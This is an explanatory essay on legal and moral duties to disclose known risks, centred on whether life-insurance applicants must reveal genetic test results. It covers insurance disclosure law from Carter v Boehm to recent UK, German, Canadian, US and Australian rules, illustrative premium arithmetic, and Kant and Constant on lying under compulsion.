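# Duties to disclose known risks: information people chose to seek and disclosure they are compelled to make

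## What is a duty to disclose a risk, and why might it matter how the risk became known?

A duty to disclose a risk is a legal or moral obligation to tell another person about a danger or likely loss that they would want to know about before acting. People applying for insurance can have this duty, as can doctors, house sellers, drug manufacturers and the developers of AI models. Most arguments about such duties concern what people must disclose and to whom. A narrower question is whether it should also matter how they learned of the risk. They may have come across the information by chance, looked for it, or learned it from a test they were required to take. Genetic testing is a good case for studying the difference because people mostly choose whether to be tested and insurers have a clear interest in the results.

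A woman whose mother and aunt both had breast cancer is tested, on her doctor's advice, for variants of BRCA1, a gene in which some inherited changes greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. She wants the result to help her decide about screening and preventive surgery. The result is positive, but she is healthy. A few months later, having taken on a mortgage, she applies for life insurance. An underwriter, who decides for the insurer whether to accept a risk and at what price, would probably charge her more after seeing the result. Does she have to tell the insurer about it?

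### Three duties she might owe

That question runs together three duties, and she could owe one of them without the others.

The duty to answer truthfully forbids her to lie or mislead when the insurer asks a question, such as whether she has had a genetic test, but it does not require her to volunteer anything. *Can Insurance Law Accommodate the Uncertainty Associated with Preliminary Genetic Information?* (Lemmens, 2004) describes a Québec case about this duty. A Mr Tremblay learned that he carried the gene for Steinert's myotonic dystrophy, a serious neurodegenerative disease, and later applied for life insurance. Asked whether he had any "physical or mental anomaly", he answered "no". He then died in a car accident, and the insurer checked his medical file and refused to pay. His widow explained that he had barely any symptoms and had led a normal life, but the court declared the policy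 void for fraud because he had known about the gene and answered falsely. Lemmens reports that people who hear of the case tend to find the result unfair, since the gene had nothing to do with the crash and Tremblay could not help carrying it.

The duty to volunteer goes further, because she would have to tell the insurer about the test even if nobody asked. In the 1970s, a Mrs Lambert renewed the insurance on her family's jewellery without mentioning her husband's recent criminal conviction. The insurer had not asked about it, and she had not lied. But when she claimed £311 for lost jewellery, the insurer cancelled the policy, and the Court of Appeal held that it was entitled to. In a joint report in 2009, the English Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which review British law, cited her case as an example of what was wrong with the rule.

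The duty to find out would have required the woman to take the test before applying, so that she had a result to disclose. Hardly anyone argues that private individuals owe this to an insurer. It applies more naturally to firms that sell products. The duty to find out can also exist without a duty to disclose. For example, a rule might require her to take a test to guide her doctor, but let the two of them keep the result private.

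A duty to volunteer is usually knowledge-triggered, meaning that it begins only when the holder knows of the risk. The woman's untested sister has no result to report. If a legal system imposes a duty to volunteer but no duty to find out, people can avoid the first by not looking. Judges have limited this somewhat. In the House of Lords case *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001), insurers accused a shipowner of turning a blind eye to the unseaworthy state of his vessel. Lord Clyde said that blind-eye knowledge requires at least a suspicion of some truth and a refusal to investigate it. The shipowner had no such suspicion. The sister does have one, given her family history, though she may also have good reasons unrelated to insurance for not wanting to know.

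### How a fact comes in and how it goes out

Cases differ in how the holder acquired the information and how it passes to somebody else, and every combination of the two occurs. The holder may have learned it by chance, by seeking it, or because someone required her to take a test. She may then volunteer it, consent to a request she is free to refuse, or hand it over under compulsion, with a penalty for refusing.

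| How the holder learned of the risk | Volunteered | Passed on with consent | Compelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| By chance | A man has a scan for a back injury, it happens to show an aneurysm, and he tells his brother to get checked | He lets a life insurer read the scan report, though he could have refused | An insurer asks about past scans, and he must answer or lose his cover |
| Sought | A woman pays for a BRCA1 test and tells her sister the result | She shows an insurer a negative result to get a lower premium | An insurer demands the results of any test she has taken, and she must report hers |
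| Required | A pilot's compulsory medical finds a heart condition, and he tells his family | He allows the examining doctor to send the finding to his life insurer | The doctor must report the finding to the licensing authority |

Most of the disagreement is about cases where someone has sought the information and another party wants to compel her to share it. The woman with the BRCA1 result is one such case, and there are two opposite views of her duty to disclose it.

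On one view, an insurance applicant may not be forced to take a genetic test, but if she has taken one, she must disclose the result. The argument is that while neither she nor the insurer knows her genetic status, the insurer can charge an average price and nobody has an advantage. Once she knows and the insurer does not, she can buy cover at a price that no longer fits her risk, and other policyholders make up the difference. Forcing her to take the test, however, would intrude on her body and might burden her with knowledge she did not want. On this view, her duty to disclose therefore depends on whether she knows her status, and her reasons for taking the test are irrelevant.

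The other view is that information a person sought at her own expense, or for her own purposes, deserves more protection from compelled disclosure than information that came to her by chance. Its best-known defence comes from contract law, where Anthony Kronman argued that people have less reason to gather costly information if they must hand it over. *Taking Information Seriously* (Craswell, 2006) gives the standard example of an oil company that surveys land at great expense because it hopes to buy it. The company would have little reason to survey if it had to show the owner what it found. In the medical version, the woman may decide not to learn about a risk if she must report whatever she learns, and her health may suffer because she cannot act on it.

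Reasoning about the oil company does not automatically apply to the woman, because the company paid for good news about somebody else's property, while she has bad news about herself and the insurer is about to risk money on it. Craswell adds that cases like the oil company's are fairly rare in the courts, and that judges more often deal with people who withheld an unfavourable fact they had learned in the ordinary course of business. Theorists also disagree about whether special effort or access counts in favour of silence. Kim Scheppele, as Craswell summarises her, would make a party disclose any risk that the other side has no reason even to be thinking about. If the other side knows that such a risk exists, the party may keep quiet about what both could have learned with equal ease, but must share what it learned through a special advantage. Insurers know that BRCA1 variants exist but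 cannot find out by themselves whether this applicant has one, so under Scheppele's test the woman would probably have to tell them.

### Why insurance is the exception

Outside insurance, contract law mostly lets people keep quiet. A seller may not lie about a house, but the buyer can inspect it, ask questions and hire a surveyor, and judges have generally left that to him. Kronman's point about incentives is one reason for this. Craswell presses another, that a duty to volunteer information is hard to specify. Someone has to decide which facts count and how prominently to present them, and many minor warnings can bury an important one. The judge and economist Richard Posner saw lies as an easier case, and Craswell quotes him calling the liar's investment in misinformation "completely wasted from a social standpoint". Craswell thinks that is a little too quick, since a misleading statement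 may also contain useful true information.

The exception for insurance goes back to *Carter v Boehm*, which the Court of King's Bench decided in 1766. George Carter was governor of Fort Marlborough, an East India Company trading post on Sumatra. Through his brother in London, he took out a one-year policy against the fort's capture by a foreign enemy, and Charles Boehm underwrote it. The French took the fort within the year. Boehm refused to pay, arguing that Carter had concealed the fort's weakness and the likelihood of a French attack, which two of Carter's letters were said to reveal. The broker conceded that he did not think Boehm would have underwritten the policy after reading those letters. Carter's lawyers replied that every merchant on the London exchange knew the fort's situation.

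Lord Mansfield, who presided, used the case to state a general rule. He called insurance a contract of speculation and said the facts that determine the odds "lie most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only" (quoted in AILA's *French attack heralds hallmark of British law*). A house buyer can hire a surveyor, but an underwriter in London could not easily inspect a fort in Sumatra, and an underwriter today cannot see an applicant's genes. Mansfield's rule, quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *Producers Must Keep Promise to Buy Insurance* (2010), requires each side to disclose facts that it privately knows and that the other neither knows nor has reason to suspect. Even an innocent omission could void the policy, because the insurer had accepted a different risk from the one it had in mind. Lawyers came to call this the duty of utmost good faith, and Fenchurch Law's *The Good, the Bad &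 the Ugly* points out that it binds the insurer as well as the insured.

Carter still won. A jury of merchants had found for him, and Mansfield saw no reason to disturb the verdict. In the passage that policyholders' lawyers remember, Mansfield said that Boehm knew the governor must have grounds for fearing an attack and had signed "without asking a question". He held that an applicant may be "innocently silent" about anything the underwriter knows, ought to know, or has waived being told. Pearson, in *Carter v Boehm: Facts and context*, notes the irony that the benchmark for modern disclosure came from a policy that was far from standard.

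Later law kept the duty but gave less attention to whether the insurer had asked. Parliament wrote the duty into the Marine Insurance Act 1906, which courts applied to every kind of insurance. Applicants had to disclose every "material circumstance" they knew of, which meant anything that would influence a prudent insurer in setting the premium or deciding whether to accept the risk. If an applicant left one out, the insurer could cancel the policy and refuse all claims, even those it would have paid had it known. From 1994 the insurer also had to show that knowing the fact would have led it to refuse cover or change the terms. The duty applied however the applicant had learned the fact. A woman with a BRCA1 result would have had to disclose it whether she had paid for the test or a hospital had found the variant while looking for something else.

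The rule worked badly for ordinary customers, most of whom had never heard of it and could not guess what an underwriter would find relevant. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Consumer Insurance Law*, the summary of the 2009 report, proposed to replace it with a duty to take reasonable care in answering the insurer's questions, and to make the remedy depend on the customer's degree of fault. The insurer pays in full if the customer's mistake was honest and reasonable. If the mistake was careless, the insurer pays what it would have owed had it known the facts, so an insurer that would have charged twice the premium pays half the claim. It may refuse the whole claim only if the misstatement was deliberate or reckless. Parliament adopted the new duty in the *Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012*, in force since April 2013. CMS's *Consumer Insurance Act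 2012* (2023) warns that an incomplete statement can still be a misrepresentation even if every word is true.

Australia made the same change for consumers in October 2021, according to DAC Beachcroft's *New duty on consumers to take reasonable care in Australia* (2021). New Zealand will follow on 15 November 2027, as MinterEllison's *Contracts of Insurance Act 2024* (2026) reports. Under the older rule, a New Zealand applicant who withholds a genetic test result risks losing the policy (Boyle, *Justice for Our Genes*, 2021).

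These countries have narrowed, or will soon narrow, consumers' duty to volunteer information to something closer to a duty to answer questions truthfully. This gives great power to whoever writes the questions, and many legislatures have since made special rules about what genetic information insurers may ask for or use.

### Four regimes and what they do to the price

Economists sort those rules into four regimes, and Bardey, De Donder and Mantilla's *How Is the Trade-off between Adverse Selection and Discrimination Risk Affected by Genetic Testing?* (2019) gives the usual definitions. Under laissez-faire, insurers may require a test and its result, so when the woman's untested sister applies, the company can tell her to take a BRCA1 test first. Under a disclosure duty, no one must take a test, but anyone who has taken one must report the result, so the sister can apply untested while the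 woman must report her positive result. Under a consent law, the tested person decides whether the insurer sees the result, so the woman can withhold hers and a cousin who tested negative can show hers to get a better price. Under strict prohibition, insurers may not use genetic results even if applicants offer them, so the cousin's negative result doesn't lower her price. Other classifications exist, such as the five categories in *Genetics and Life Insurance* (2017) from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body.

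Some invented figures show what is at stake between them. Suppose that 1,000 women each want a policy paying £10,000, that one in ten is at high risk, and that the chance of a claim is 40% for a high-risk woman and 10% for the rest. In the notation of Bardey and colleagues, an untested woman's chance of a claim is

p_U = λp_H + (1 − λ)p_L

where λ is the high-risk share and p_H and p_L are the two groups' chances. Here that comes to 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13. An insurer that only breaks even charges her £1,300.

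Under a disclosure duty, a woman who takes the test exchanges a certain premium of £1,300 for a nine in ten chance of paying £1,000 and a one in ten chance of paying £4,000. The average is still £1,300, but if she dislikes the uncertainty, she has a reason not to take the test. This is discrimination risk, the chance that a test result, once disclosed, raises the tested person's premium or leaves her without cover. This happened to the woman with the BRCA1 variant, who was asked for £4,000 because she took a test that her sister did not take.

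A consent law removes that danger but introduces adverse selection, in which people who know they are at high risk buy more insurance at a price set for average risk. The woman might take out twice the cover she had planned. Even if everyone buys the same amount, the premium rises for those who show no result. Suppose half of the 1,000 women take the test, and the share at high risk is the same in both halves. The 450 with good results disclose them and pay £1,000. The 50 with bad results don't disclose them and are priced with the 500 untested women, which raises the break-even premium for that group from £1,300 to about £1,550. The effect in real markets may be larger or smaller. Lemmens cites actuarial work on BRCA testing which concluded that insurers could control the cost as long as they had correct family histories.

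The higher premium gives untested women a new reason to test, since a good result lets them leave the expensive pool. If 900 of the 1,000 test, those who show no result pay about £2,580. This is unravelling, in which people come to read silence as bad news, so nearly everyone discloses. An underwriter who sees most applicants produce a negative BRCA1 test will start to assume that an applicant who produces none has tested positive. In Bardey and colleagues' model, unravelling is incomplete because testing is still uncommon, and an applicant who shows no result may never have taken a test. As testing spreads, that explanation becomes less likely, and a woman whose legal right to keep her result private costs her £1,580 is close to being compelled to disclose, as in the grid's compelled column.

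## Must people tell insurers the results of genetic tests they chose to take?

Whether the woman with the BRCA1 variant has to tell an insurer her result depends on where she lives and sometimes on how much cover she wants. The table shows the rules that apply when she buys life insurance, and whether her cousin could use a negative result to pay less.

| Where they apply | Must she report her positive result if the insurer asks? | Can the cousin's negative result lower her premium? | Regime |
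|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Consent law, with a disclosure duty for Huntington's disease above £500,000 |
| Germany, up to €300,000 | No | No | Strict prohibition |
| Germany, above €300,000 | Yes | Yes | Disclosure duty |
| Canada | No | Yes, with her written consent | Consent law |
| United States | Yes, unless state law forbids the question | Yes, unless state law forbids it | Laissez-faire under federal law |
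| Australia, from 8 October 2026 | No | Yes, if she volunteers it and consents in writing | Consent law, for favourable results only |

### Britain, Germany, Canada and the United States

British insurers follow the *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2018), a voluntary agreement between HM Government and the Association of British Insurers. It has no legal force, but the association makes compliance a condition of membership. Insurers promise not to require or press anyone to take a genetic test. They may ask for the result of a predictive test, which estimates future risk in someone without symptoms, only if the Code lists the condition and the policy exceeds a financial limit. The only condition listed is Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, and only for life cover above £500,000. If an applicant discloses any other predictive result, the insurer may use it only in the applicant's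 favour. Results of diagnostic tests, which confirm or rule out a disease in someone with symptoms, count as ordinary medical information.

The Code mostly treats test results the same however an applicant obtained them, so a kit bought online counts the same as a test ordered by a doctor. However, nobody has to report results obtained exclusively through scientific research. A man who learns as a research volunteer that he has the Huntington's variant need not disclose it when he applies for £600,000 of life cover. If his brother then takes a clinical test because of that finding, the brother must report his own result. Insurers also do not ask about tests taken after cover has started.

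German law is stricter for smaller policies but looser for larger ones. According to the summary of the statute in DRZE's *Predictive Genetic Testing*, insurers may not require a test, or demand, receive or use the result of an earlier one. The ban on receiving results stops the cousin from using hers. For life, disability and care policies worth more than €300,000, or €30,000 a year, insurers may demand existing results but still may not require a test. Consumer and industry groups disagreed about this exception when the law was in draft. Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, the federation of consumer organisations, opposed any use of genetic tests in insurance, while BVK, an association of insurance agents, supported limiting the ban to smaller policies.

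Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it a crime to require a genetic test, or disclosure of a result, as a condition of a contract. It is also a crime for a company to collect or use a result without the person's written consent. The maximum penalty is a fine of C$1 million and five years in prison. The Act covers diagnostic as well as predictive tests. It does not stop an insurer that has written consent from using a bad result, which British insurers have promised to ignore.

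The government of Québec asked its Court of Appeal whether the federal Parliament had the power to pass this law, and the court said no. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the Act by five votes to four. The majority accepted it as criminal law, while the dissenters thought it really regulated contracts and insurance, which are provincial matters. Because the ruling was about who may legislate, it left open whether applicants or insurers have the better moral case.

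In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) restricts health insurers and employers. Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage* points out that GINA covers no other type of insurance. The woman's health insurer may not raise her premium because of the BRCA1 result, but a life insurer may ask for it, and federal law does not stop that insurer from telling her sister to take a test. States can make their own rules, and the *Model Act Regarding Life Insurers’ Use of Genetic Information* (2025) from NCOIL, a council of state legislators who work on insurance, is a draft law they could adopt.

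### Australia's ban

Until 2026 Australia relied on the industry's own rules, as Britain still does. From 2019 a moratorium stopped life insurers from asking about genetic tests except for larger policies. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, gives the limits as A$500,000 for death or total permanent disability cover, A$200,000 for critical illness cover and A$4,000 a month for income protection. A Monash University report in 2023 found that the moratorium did not do enough to prevent discrimination. On 1 April 2026 the Australian Parliament approved a legal ban. The statute, *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026), governs life insurance decisions from 8 October 2026. Clyde & Co's *The Prohibition on Adverse Genetic Testing in Life Insurance* (2026) describes it as a clear departure from self-regulation. The Act has no financial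 limit, so the woman may keep her result private whether she wants A$100,000 of cover or A$5 million.

The ban applies to "protected genetic information", which includes the result of any genetic test that the applicant or a blood relative has taken, and the fact that one of them has taken a test, intends to, or has been advised to. An insurer therefore cannot avoid the ban by asking only whether the applicant has had a test. Once a doctor has clinically diagnosed a disease, the insurer may know its name, usual course and treatment, even if a genetic test led to the diagnosis, but it still may not use the test result itself.

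The Australian Treasury's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026), which accompanied draft regulations under the Act, gives the example of Lynch syndrome, an inherited predisposition to bowel and other cancers. A positive test for the syndrome is protected information, but a diagnosis of colon cancer is not. The draft names 14 predispositions, including Huntington's disease and the BRCA1 and BRCA2 cancer syndromes, because doctors often use the same name for a predisposition and a disease. Tests for unlisted predispositions have the same protection.

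Insurers may not "solicit" protected information. An insurer solicits if it requests a result, encourages someone to provide one, offers an incentive, recommends a test, or asks for a kind of information that includes genetic results. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the government's explanatory memorandum gives requests for full medical records as an example of the last.

An insurer commits a strict liability offence if it makes a decision based on underwriting for which anyone solicited or used protected information. A prosecutor need not prove that the insurer meant to break the law. The maximum fine is 60 penalty units, and a separate civil penalty can reach 5,000 units. The government sets the value of a unit. The insurer is liable even if the information did not affect the premium or the insurer paid another company to do the underwriting. Parliament also changed disability discrimination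 law so that an insurer can no longer defend such a decision as reasonable.

The one exception is for results that help the applicant. The insurer can take the cousin's negative result into account if she knowingly provides it without prompting and consents in writing to its use. Her doctor or agent may pass it on for her. Using the result must not disadvantage her or anyone else with an interest in the policy. The financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, may approve a form for the consent. If a dispute reaches court, the insurer has to point to evidence that it met these conditions.

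Under the Act, applicants also no longer have to volunteer protected genetic information. Withholding it is not a misrepresentation or a breach of the duty of disclosure, and an insurer may not later treat an undiagnosed predisposition as a pre-existing condition. The protection covers results obtained before the ban, but for an existing policy it applies only to changes in the terms. Applicants must still answer questions about symptoms and diagnoses truthfully. LSJ (2026), an Australian law journal, warns that deliberately concealing health information can void a policy and that travel insurers may still ask about genetic tests.

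The ban may leave insurers an indirect way to learn a result. A woman with a BRCA1 variant may have breast scans every year from an early age, and an underwriter who hears about the scans can guess the reason. The Australian Human Rights Commission (2025) recommended that protected information include genetic facts inferred from this kind of medical surveillance. The Act's definition does not expressly include them, although regulations could add them.

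### Arguments for telling

Lord Mansfield argued for disclosure on the ground that an underwriter cannot price a risk that only the other side can see. In the invented figures used earlier, a high-risk woman who pays the average price of £1,300 for a £10,000 policy receives cover with an expected value of £4,000. She gains £2,700 at other customers' expense, or £27,000 if she buys ten such policies. Long contracts add to the insurer's difficulty. The UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026), a three-year review of the British Code, notes that life insurers generally assess an applicant once, usually cannot change the terms afterwards, and may face a claim 50 years later.

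The best reply is that this reasoning is correct but the problem is smaller than it suggests. According to the same review, British insurers remain largely content with their protection against hidden information and have not applied to add a condition to the list in over 20 years. They also still have access to family histories and diagnostic results, which limits what an applicant can hide. Their experience is reassuring, but it comes from a period when relatively few healthy people took predictive tests, and the government now wants to offer genomic testing across the population.

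People who withhold a bad test result gain more from a larger policy, so it matters much more that the insurer knows what the applicant knows for a £5 million policy than for one that pays off an ordinary mortgage. Disclosure thresholds reflect this. In 2024, 93% of new British life policies fell below the £500,000 limit, so the exception requiring disclosure of Huntington's disease results above that limit affects very few people. Australia's decision to have no limit is harder to defend on this point, since someone who has just received a very bad result could buy an exceptionally large policy at the standard price.

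Other policyholders can also complain that silence is unfair to them. A premium is actuarially fair if it equals the claims the insurer expects from that customer, given what it knows. When the high-risk woman pays £1,300, so does a low-risk woman whose expected claims are £1,000, and the extra £300 goes towards somebody else's cover. BVK's answer is that in all insurance, low-risk customers stand in solidarity with high-risk ones. But on that reasoning insurers should not charge smokers or 70-year-olds more either, and few people would accept that.

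A better answer is that actuarial fairness depends on what the insurer knows. Before anyone could test for BRCA1, £1,300 was an actuarially fair premium for all 1,000 women in the example. The test made a £1,000 price possible for some of them, but that doesn't mean they had a right to it all along. An insurer can use actuarial fairness to set a premium from the facts it has, but a legislature needs some other basis for deciding which facts the insurer should have. Australia already has different rules for different products. According to LSJ, private health insurers there may not vary premiums by age, gender or medical history, while life insurers price each applicant individually.

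Not all insurers want the information. The Council of Australian Life Insurers (CALI) reports in its *Latest submissions* that its members have consistently supported a legal ban. Their support is good evidence that they do not expect the ban to ruin them, but weaker evidence that it is fair to customers. If every insurer is under the same ban, none can attract another's low-risk customers by demanding tests, and all can pass the cost on.

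Disclosure does not guarantee a fair price either. PPS Mutual (2026), an Australian insurer, describes a woman with a BRCA variant who had preventive surgery and still faced higher premiums and an exclusion for cancer. If the account is accurate, her insurer charged her for a risk she had already greatly reduced. Taking the test allowed her to reduce it, so the test may have saved the insurer money.

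Another argument for telling insurers is that a genetic result is no different from a cholesterol reading or a family history. All three can predict disease in someone who feels well, and genes influence all of them. The opposing view, that genetic information needs its own rules, is called genetic exceptionalism.

Existing laws make the exceptionalist's position look awkward because people at lower risk can end up paying more than people at higher risk. In Britain and Australia, an insurer may charge the woman more because her mother and aunt had breast cancer, but it may not use her BRCA1 result against her. An adopted woman who has the same variant but knows nothing about her relatives pays the standard price. The cousin without the variant may pay extra for her family history unless she produces a negative test.

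It is also hard to say which tests count as genetic. The British Code explicitly excludes cholesterol tests. In Australia, genetic testing includes analysing proteins, biomarkers and metabolites to predict a person's risk of future disease, which could cover a cholesterol test that a doctor orders to estimate the risk of a heart attack. Regulations can exclude particular tests, so this interpretation may change. The draft Australian list includes familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited condition that causes very high cholesterol. Insurers may not use the DNA test for this condition, but it is less clear whether they may use a blood test that points to it.

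Defenders of special rules can reply that DNA results differ in degree. They may reveal a danger decades in advance, a person cannot change the variant, and one person's result can also provide information about her relatives. Lawmakers often have to draw lines where differences are only of degree. But this line is becoming harder to apply. In the British government's call for evidence, which drew 57 responses, over 70% of respondents said they would be unsure whether to call some genetic tests predictive or diagnostic. The government's review also notes that AI can make accurate health predictions from existing data without a genetic test.

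The comparison with cholesterol therefore shows that the rules are inconsistent, but not that people must disclose genetic results. A legislature could remove the inconsistency by letting insurers use both kinds of test or neither.

### Arguments for silence

The most common argument against disclosure is that people do not choose their genes. The woman did nothing to acquire her variant, and a higher premium adds a financial loss to a medical one. But insurers also price many other things that people did not choose. LSJ lists medical history, family history, age, smoking and occupation among the factors that life insurers consider, and only smoking and occupation involve much choice. Anyone who makes this argument must either object to most life underwriting or explain why insurers should treat genes differently from a childhood illness.

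Ireland has extended similar protection to people who have had cancer. A recent law requires insurers to disregard a past cancer when someone applies for up to €650,000 of mortgage protection on a main home. The Journal's *Cancer survivors now have 'right to be forgotten'* reports that the applicant must have finished active treatment and been in complete remission for five years. The rule seems to be based on people's need for the insurance to buy a home, and it does not depend on genes.

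People's need for life cover is a better argument for letting them withhold test results than bad luck alone. A lender may require life cover before it grants a mortgage, and parents use it to provide for their children if they die early. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *New protections end genetic discrimination in life insurance* (2026), the disability discrimination commissioner, Rosemary Kayess, argues that people should not have to choose between their health and their financial future.

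The best reply is that the need for access to housing supports a basic amount of cover for everyone, including people who are already ill, but not unlimited cover at the standard price. A man with symptoms of Huntington's disease needs a home as much as his sister who has the variant but no symptoms. Australian insurers may consider his diagnosis but not her test result. If access to housing is the reason for the ban, leaving him out needs a separate justification.

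Privacy is another reason for applicants to refuse, since a genetic result may be among the most personal facts about them. But insurers already see psychiatric records and details of people's drinking, and the law usually deals with this by requiring consent and confidentiality. Many applicants would also be content for an underwriter to see a result if it could not affect the price, which suggests that they object mainly to its use. The privacy argument is stronger for relatives. The woman's BRCA1 result reveals that her sister may have the variant too, and her sister has not consented to that disclosure. Both the British Code and the Australian Act stop insurers from asking an applicant for a relative's test results.

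The last argument is that people who take a test for medical reasons have not consented to its use in underwriting. The woman agreed to let a laboratory examine her DNA so that she and her doctor could plan her care. An insurer can answer that patients also have blood tests and scans for medical reasons, and insurers may still ask about them. So the lack of consent cannot by itself distinguish genetic tests from other medical tests.

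Governments usually also argue that people may avoid useful tests if insurers can see the results. The Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026) gives this as the reason for the ban. This argument is stronger than the one from consent, provided that fear of disclosure changes what people do. The British review had only anecdotal reports of people delaying tests and promised to gather better evidence.

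### Does choosing a test mean accepting disclosure?

The rule that insurers may not require genetic tests, but applicants must disclose existing results, still applies in Germany for large policies and in Britain for Huntington's disease. One defence of it is that the applicant chose to take the test. If she knew that insurers could ask for the result, she accepted that consequence along with the medical benefit.

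But people do not agree to everything they can foresee. A tenant who complains about a leaking roof may foresee that the landlord will raise the rent in revenge, but her complaint does not give him the right to do so. If the insurer has a right to the BRCA1 result, that right must have another basis, such as fairness to other customers. That basis would apply equally to a variant the customer learned of by accident, so her choice to take the test adds very little to the insurer's claim.

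An insurer might argue that if clinics warned patients in advance, taking the test would count as agreeing to disclose the result. A warning would make it fairer to hold patients to the rule, because they could plan around it, but it would not make the rule itself fair. A patient may need the result to decide on surgery, and she has little real choice if she can keep it from an insurer only by not taking the test. The rules can also change after she has taken it. The Australian ban helps people who took tests under the old moratorium, but a country that weakened its protections could give insurers access to results that were protected when people obtained them.

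As genetic testing becomes routine, it will also be harder to say that people chose to be tested. The Generation Study in England is evaluating whole genome sequencing in 100,000 newborns, who cannot decide for themselves. The British Code exempts results that come only from research, but the government also plans a genomic service for everyone in England by the end of the decade. Once doctors offer these tests as part of ordinary care, many patients will be tested without having done much more than go to the doctor.

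A disclosure duty also makes the price of insurance depend on whether people buy it before or after they take a test. Suppose two women have the same BRCA1 variant and want the same £10,000 policy. One buys it for £1,300 and takes the test a month later. The other takes the test first and pays £4,000. A defender of the duty can fairly say that this difference is not arbitrary, because the first woman and her insurer were equally ignorant when they made the contract, whereas the second woman had an advantage. But in practice the duty rewards people who know the rules, and it gives a patient a reason to postpone a test that her doctor thinks she needs now.

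A duty to disclose is most convincing when someone knows of a grave and nearly certain risk and wants an unusually large policy. The applicant could then gain a great deal by hiding the result, and is asking for more than basic security. Britain's exception for Huntington's disease comes close to this case. Its exemption for research results has to be justified by scientists' need for volunteers, because the research volunteer with £600,000 of cover has the same advantage over the insurer as his brother, who was tested outside research.

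### Good results and the people who stay silent

Under a consent law, unravelling can make it expensive for the woman to refuse to show her result. Her consent is still voluntary if the insurer gives the cousin a discount and leaves everyone else's premium unchanged, but not if the insurer funds that discount by charging more to people who show no result.

In Britain, a good result mainly helps someone whose family history would otherwise raise her premium. A person with no family history already pays the standard price and gains nothing from a negative test. Unravelling is therefore most likely among people with affected relatives. Suppose that 100 women each have a parent with the BRCA1 variant, so that about half of them inherited it, and that the chances of a claim are 40% and 10% as before. With no test results, the break-even premium for a £10,000 policy is £2,500. Now suppose that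 half of the women take the test, and that the 25 with good results show them and pay £1,000. The remaining 75 include 50 women at high risk and 25 at low risk, so their premium rises to

(50 × £4,000 + 25 × £1,000) / 75 = £3,000.

If all 100 take the test, only the 50 women with the variant stay silent, and they pay £4,000. The insurer has never seen their results, only their family histories and the claims of earlier customers like them, and neither the British Code nor the Australian Act appears to forbid using those. The Australian condition that a volunteered result must not disadvantage anyone protects the people covered by that policy, but not other applicants whose premiums rise because the cousin has left their group.

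Britain and Australia differ in how much they encourage people to volunteer favourable test results. British insurers promise to explain, before an applicant completes the form, how a favourable result could affect their decision, and the Code suggests that applicants consider this when they compare insurers. An Australian insurer that advertised a discount for negative BRCA1 tests would probably be soliciting results, because the Act treats an incentive as solicitation. The Australian rule should slow unravelling, but partly because people with good results may never learn that they could pay less.

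British insurers received 2,700 predictive test results in 2024, up from 1,937 in 2018, but there are no good figures on how many of them lowered a premium. The UK government's *Results of the Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance call for evidence* reports that some respondents wanted negative results to reduce premiums, to encourage people to take tests, while others wanted to remove even Huntington's disease from the list of conditions for which insurers may request results.

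Strict prohibition removes the pressure by stopping insurers from using good results as well as bad ones. In the example, all 100 women would pay £2,500, assuming that those with the variant did not buy extra cover and those without it did not drop out. A woman with a good result would lose the £1,500 discount that a consent law could give her, and a woman with a bad result would avoid a £1,500 increase. BVK does not object to the lost discount, on the ground that people at low risk should support those at high risk. The woman with the good result may disagree, since she would be paying for a risk she has shown she does not have. But she has escaped the greater risk of cancer, while under a consent law the other woman would have both that risk and the higher premium. If the law is meant to leave people free to keep a bad result private, it has to limit what insurers can offer for a good one,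 as Germany does for policies up to €300,000.

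## Does being compelled to answer change the duty to be honest?

Rules about what insurers may ask protect the woman with the BRCA1 variant only if insurers follow them. Suppose she applies for life insurance in Australia under the new ban, and the insurer's online form still includes the question "Have you ever had a predictive genetic test?" The insurer is breaking the law, but she has to enter an answer to get the policy she wants.

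She can refuse to answer, for example by writing that the insurer may not ask. She can evade the question with a true statement such as "I have always been healthy". Or she can lie and write "no". Refusing leaves the insurer without an answer but tells it nothing false. Evading is a polite refusal if she is only changing the subject. But if she wants the insurer to conclude that she has never had a test, she is misleading it, and the duty to answer truthfully forbids misleading as well as lying.

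Compulsion also varies in strength, depending on the penalty for silence. A judge can jail a witness for refusing to speak, and an armed man can kill someone for it. The insurer can only turn the woman away, though that may prevent her from getting a mortgage. Almost everyone accepts that a person under wrongful pressure may refuse to answer, but people disagree about whether she may also lie.

### Kant, Constant and the murderer at the door

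In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant attacked "a German philosopher" for claiming that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is chasing is hiding in our house. Constant's argument has four premises:

1. Every duty corresponds to a right that somebody else holds.
2. We therefore owe the truth only to people who have a right to it.
3. Nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.
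4. The truth about where the friend is would injure him.

So we do not owe the murderer the truth, and may lie to him.

Immanuel Kant took himself to be the German philosopher Constant meant, and replied in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. He called a "right to the truth" a meaningless expression, because truth is not a possession to grant to one person and refuse to another. This dismisses the phrase too quickly, since Constant could simply mean a right not to be deceived. Constant's argument has a more serious gap. It shows at most that we need not give the murderer the information, and we could withhold it by keeping quiet. The woman need not tell a stranger on a bus her test results, but it doesn't follow that she may make some up.

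Kant's own argument is about what lies do to everyone else:

1. Contracts, and the rights that people base on them, depend on people being able to believe one another's declarations.
2. Anyone who lies does what they can to make declarations in general less credible, and so wrongs humanity as well as, or instead of, the hearer.
3. A person who unjustly forces me to speak cannot complain if I lie to him, but he also cannot release me from a duty that I owe to everyone.

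When I cannot avoid answering, I must therefore answer truthfully, however much harm follows.

Kant limits this conclusion to cases in which a person "cannot avoid answering Yes or No", so it does not rule out staying silent. He also concedes, though people often overlook it, that the lie does not wrong the murderer himself.

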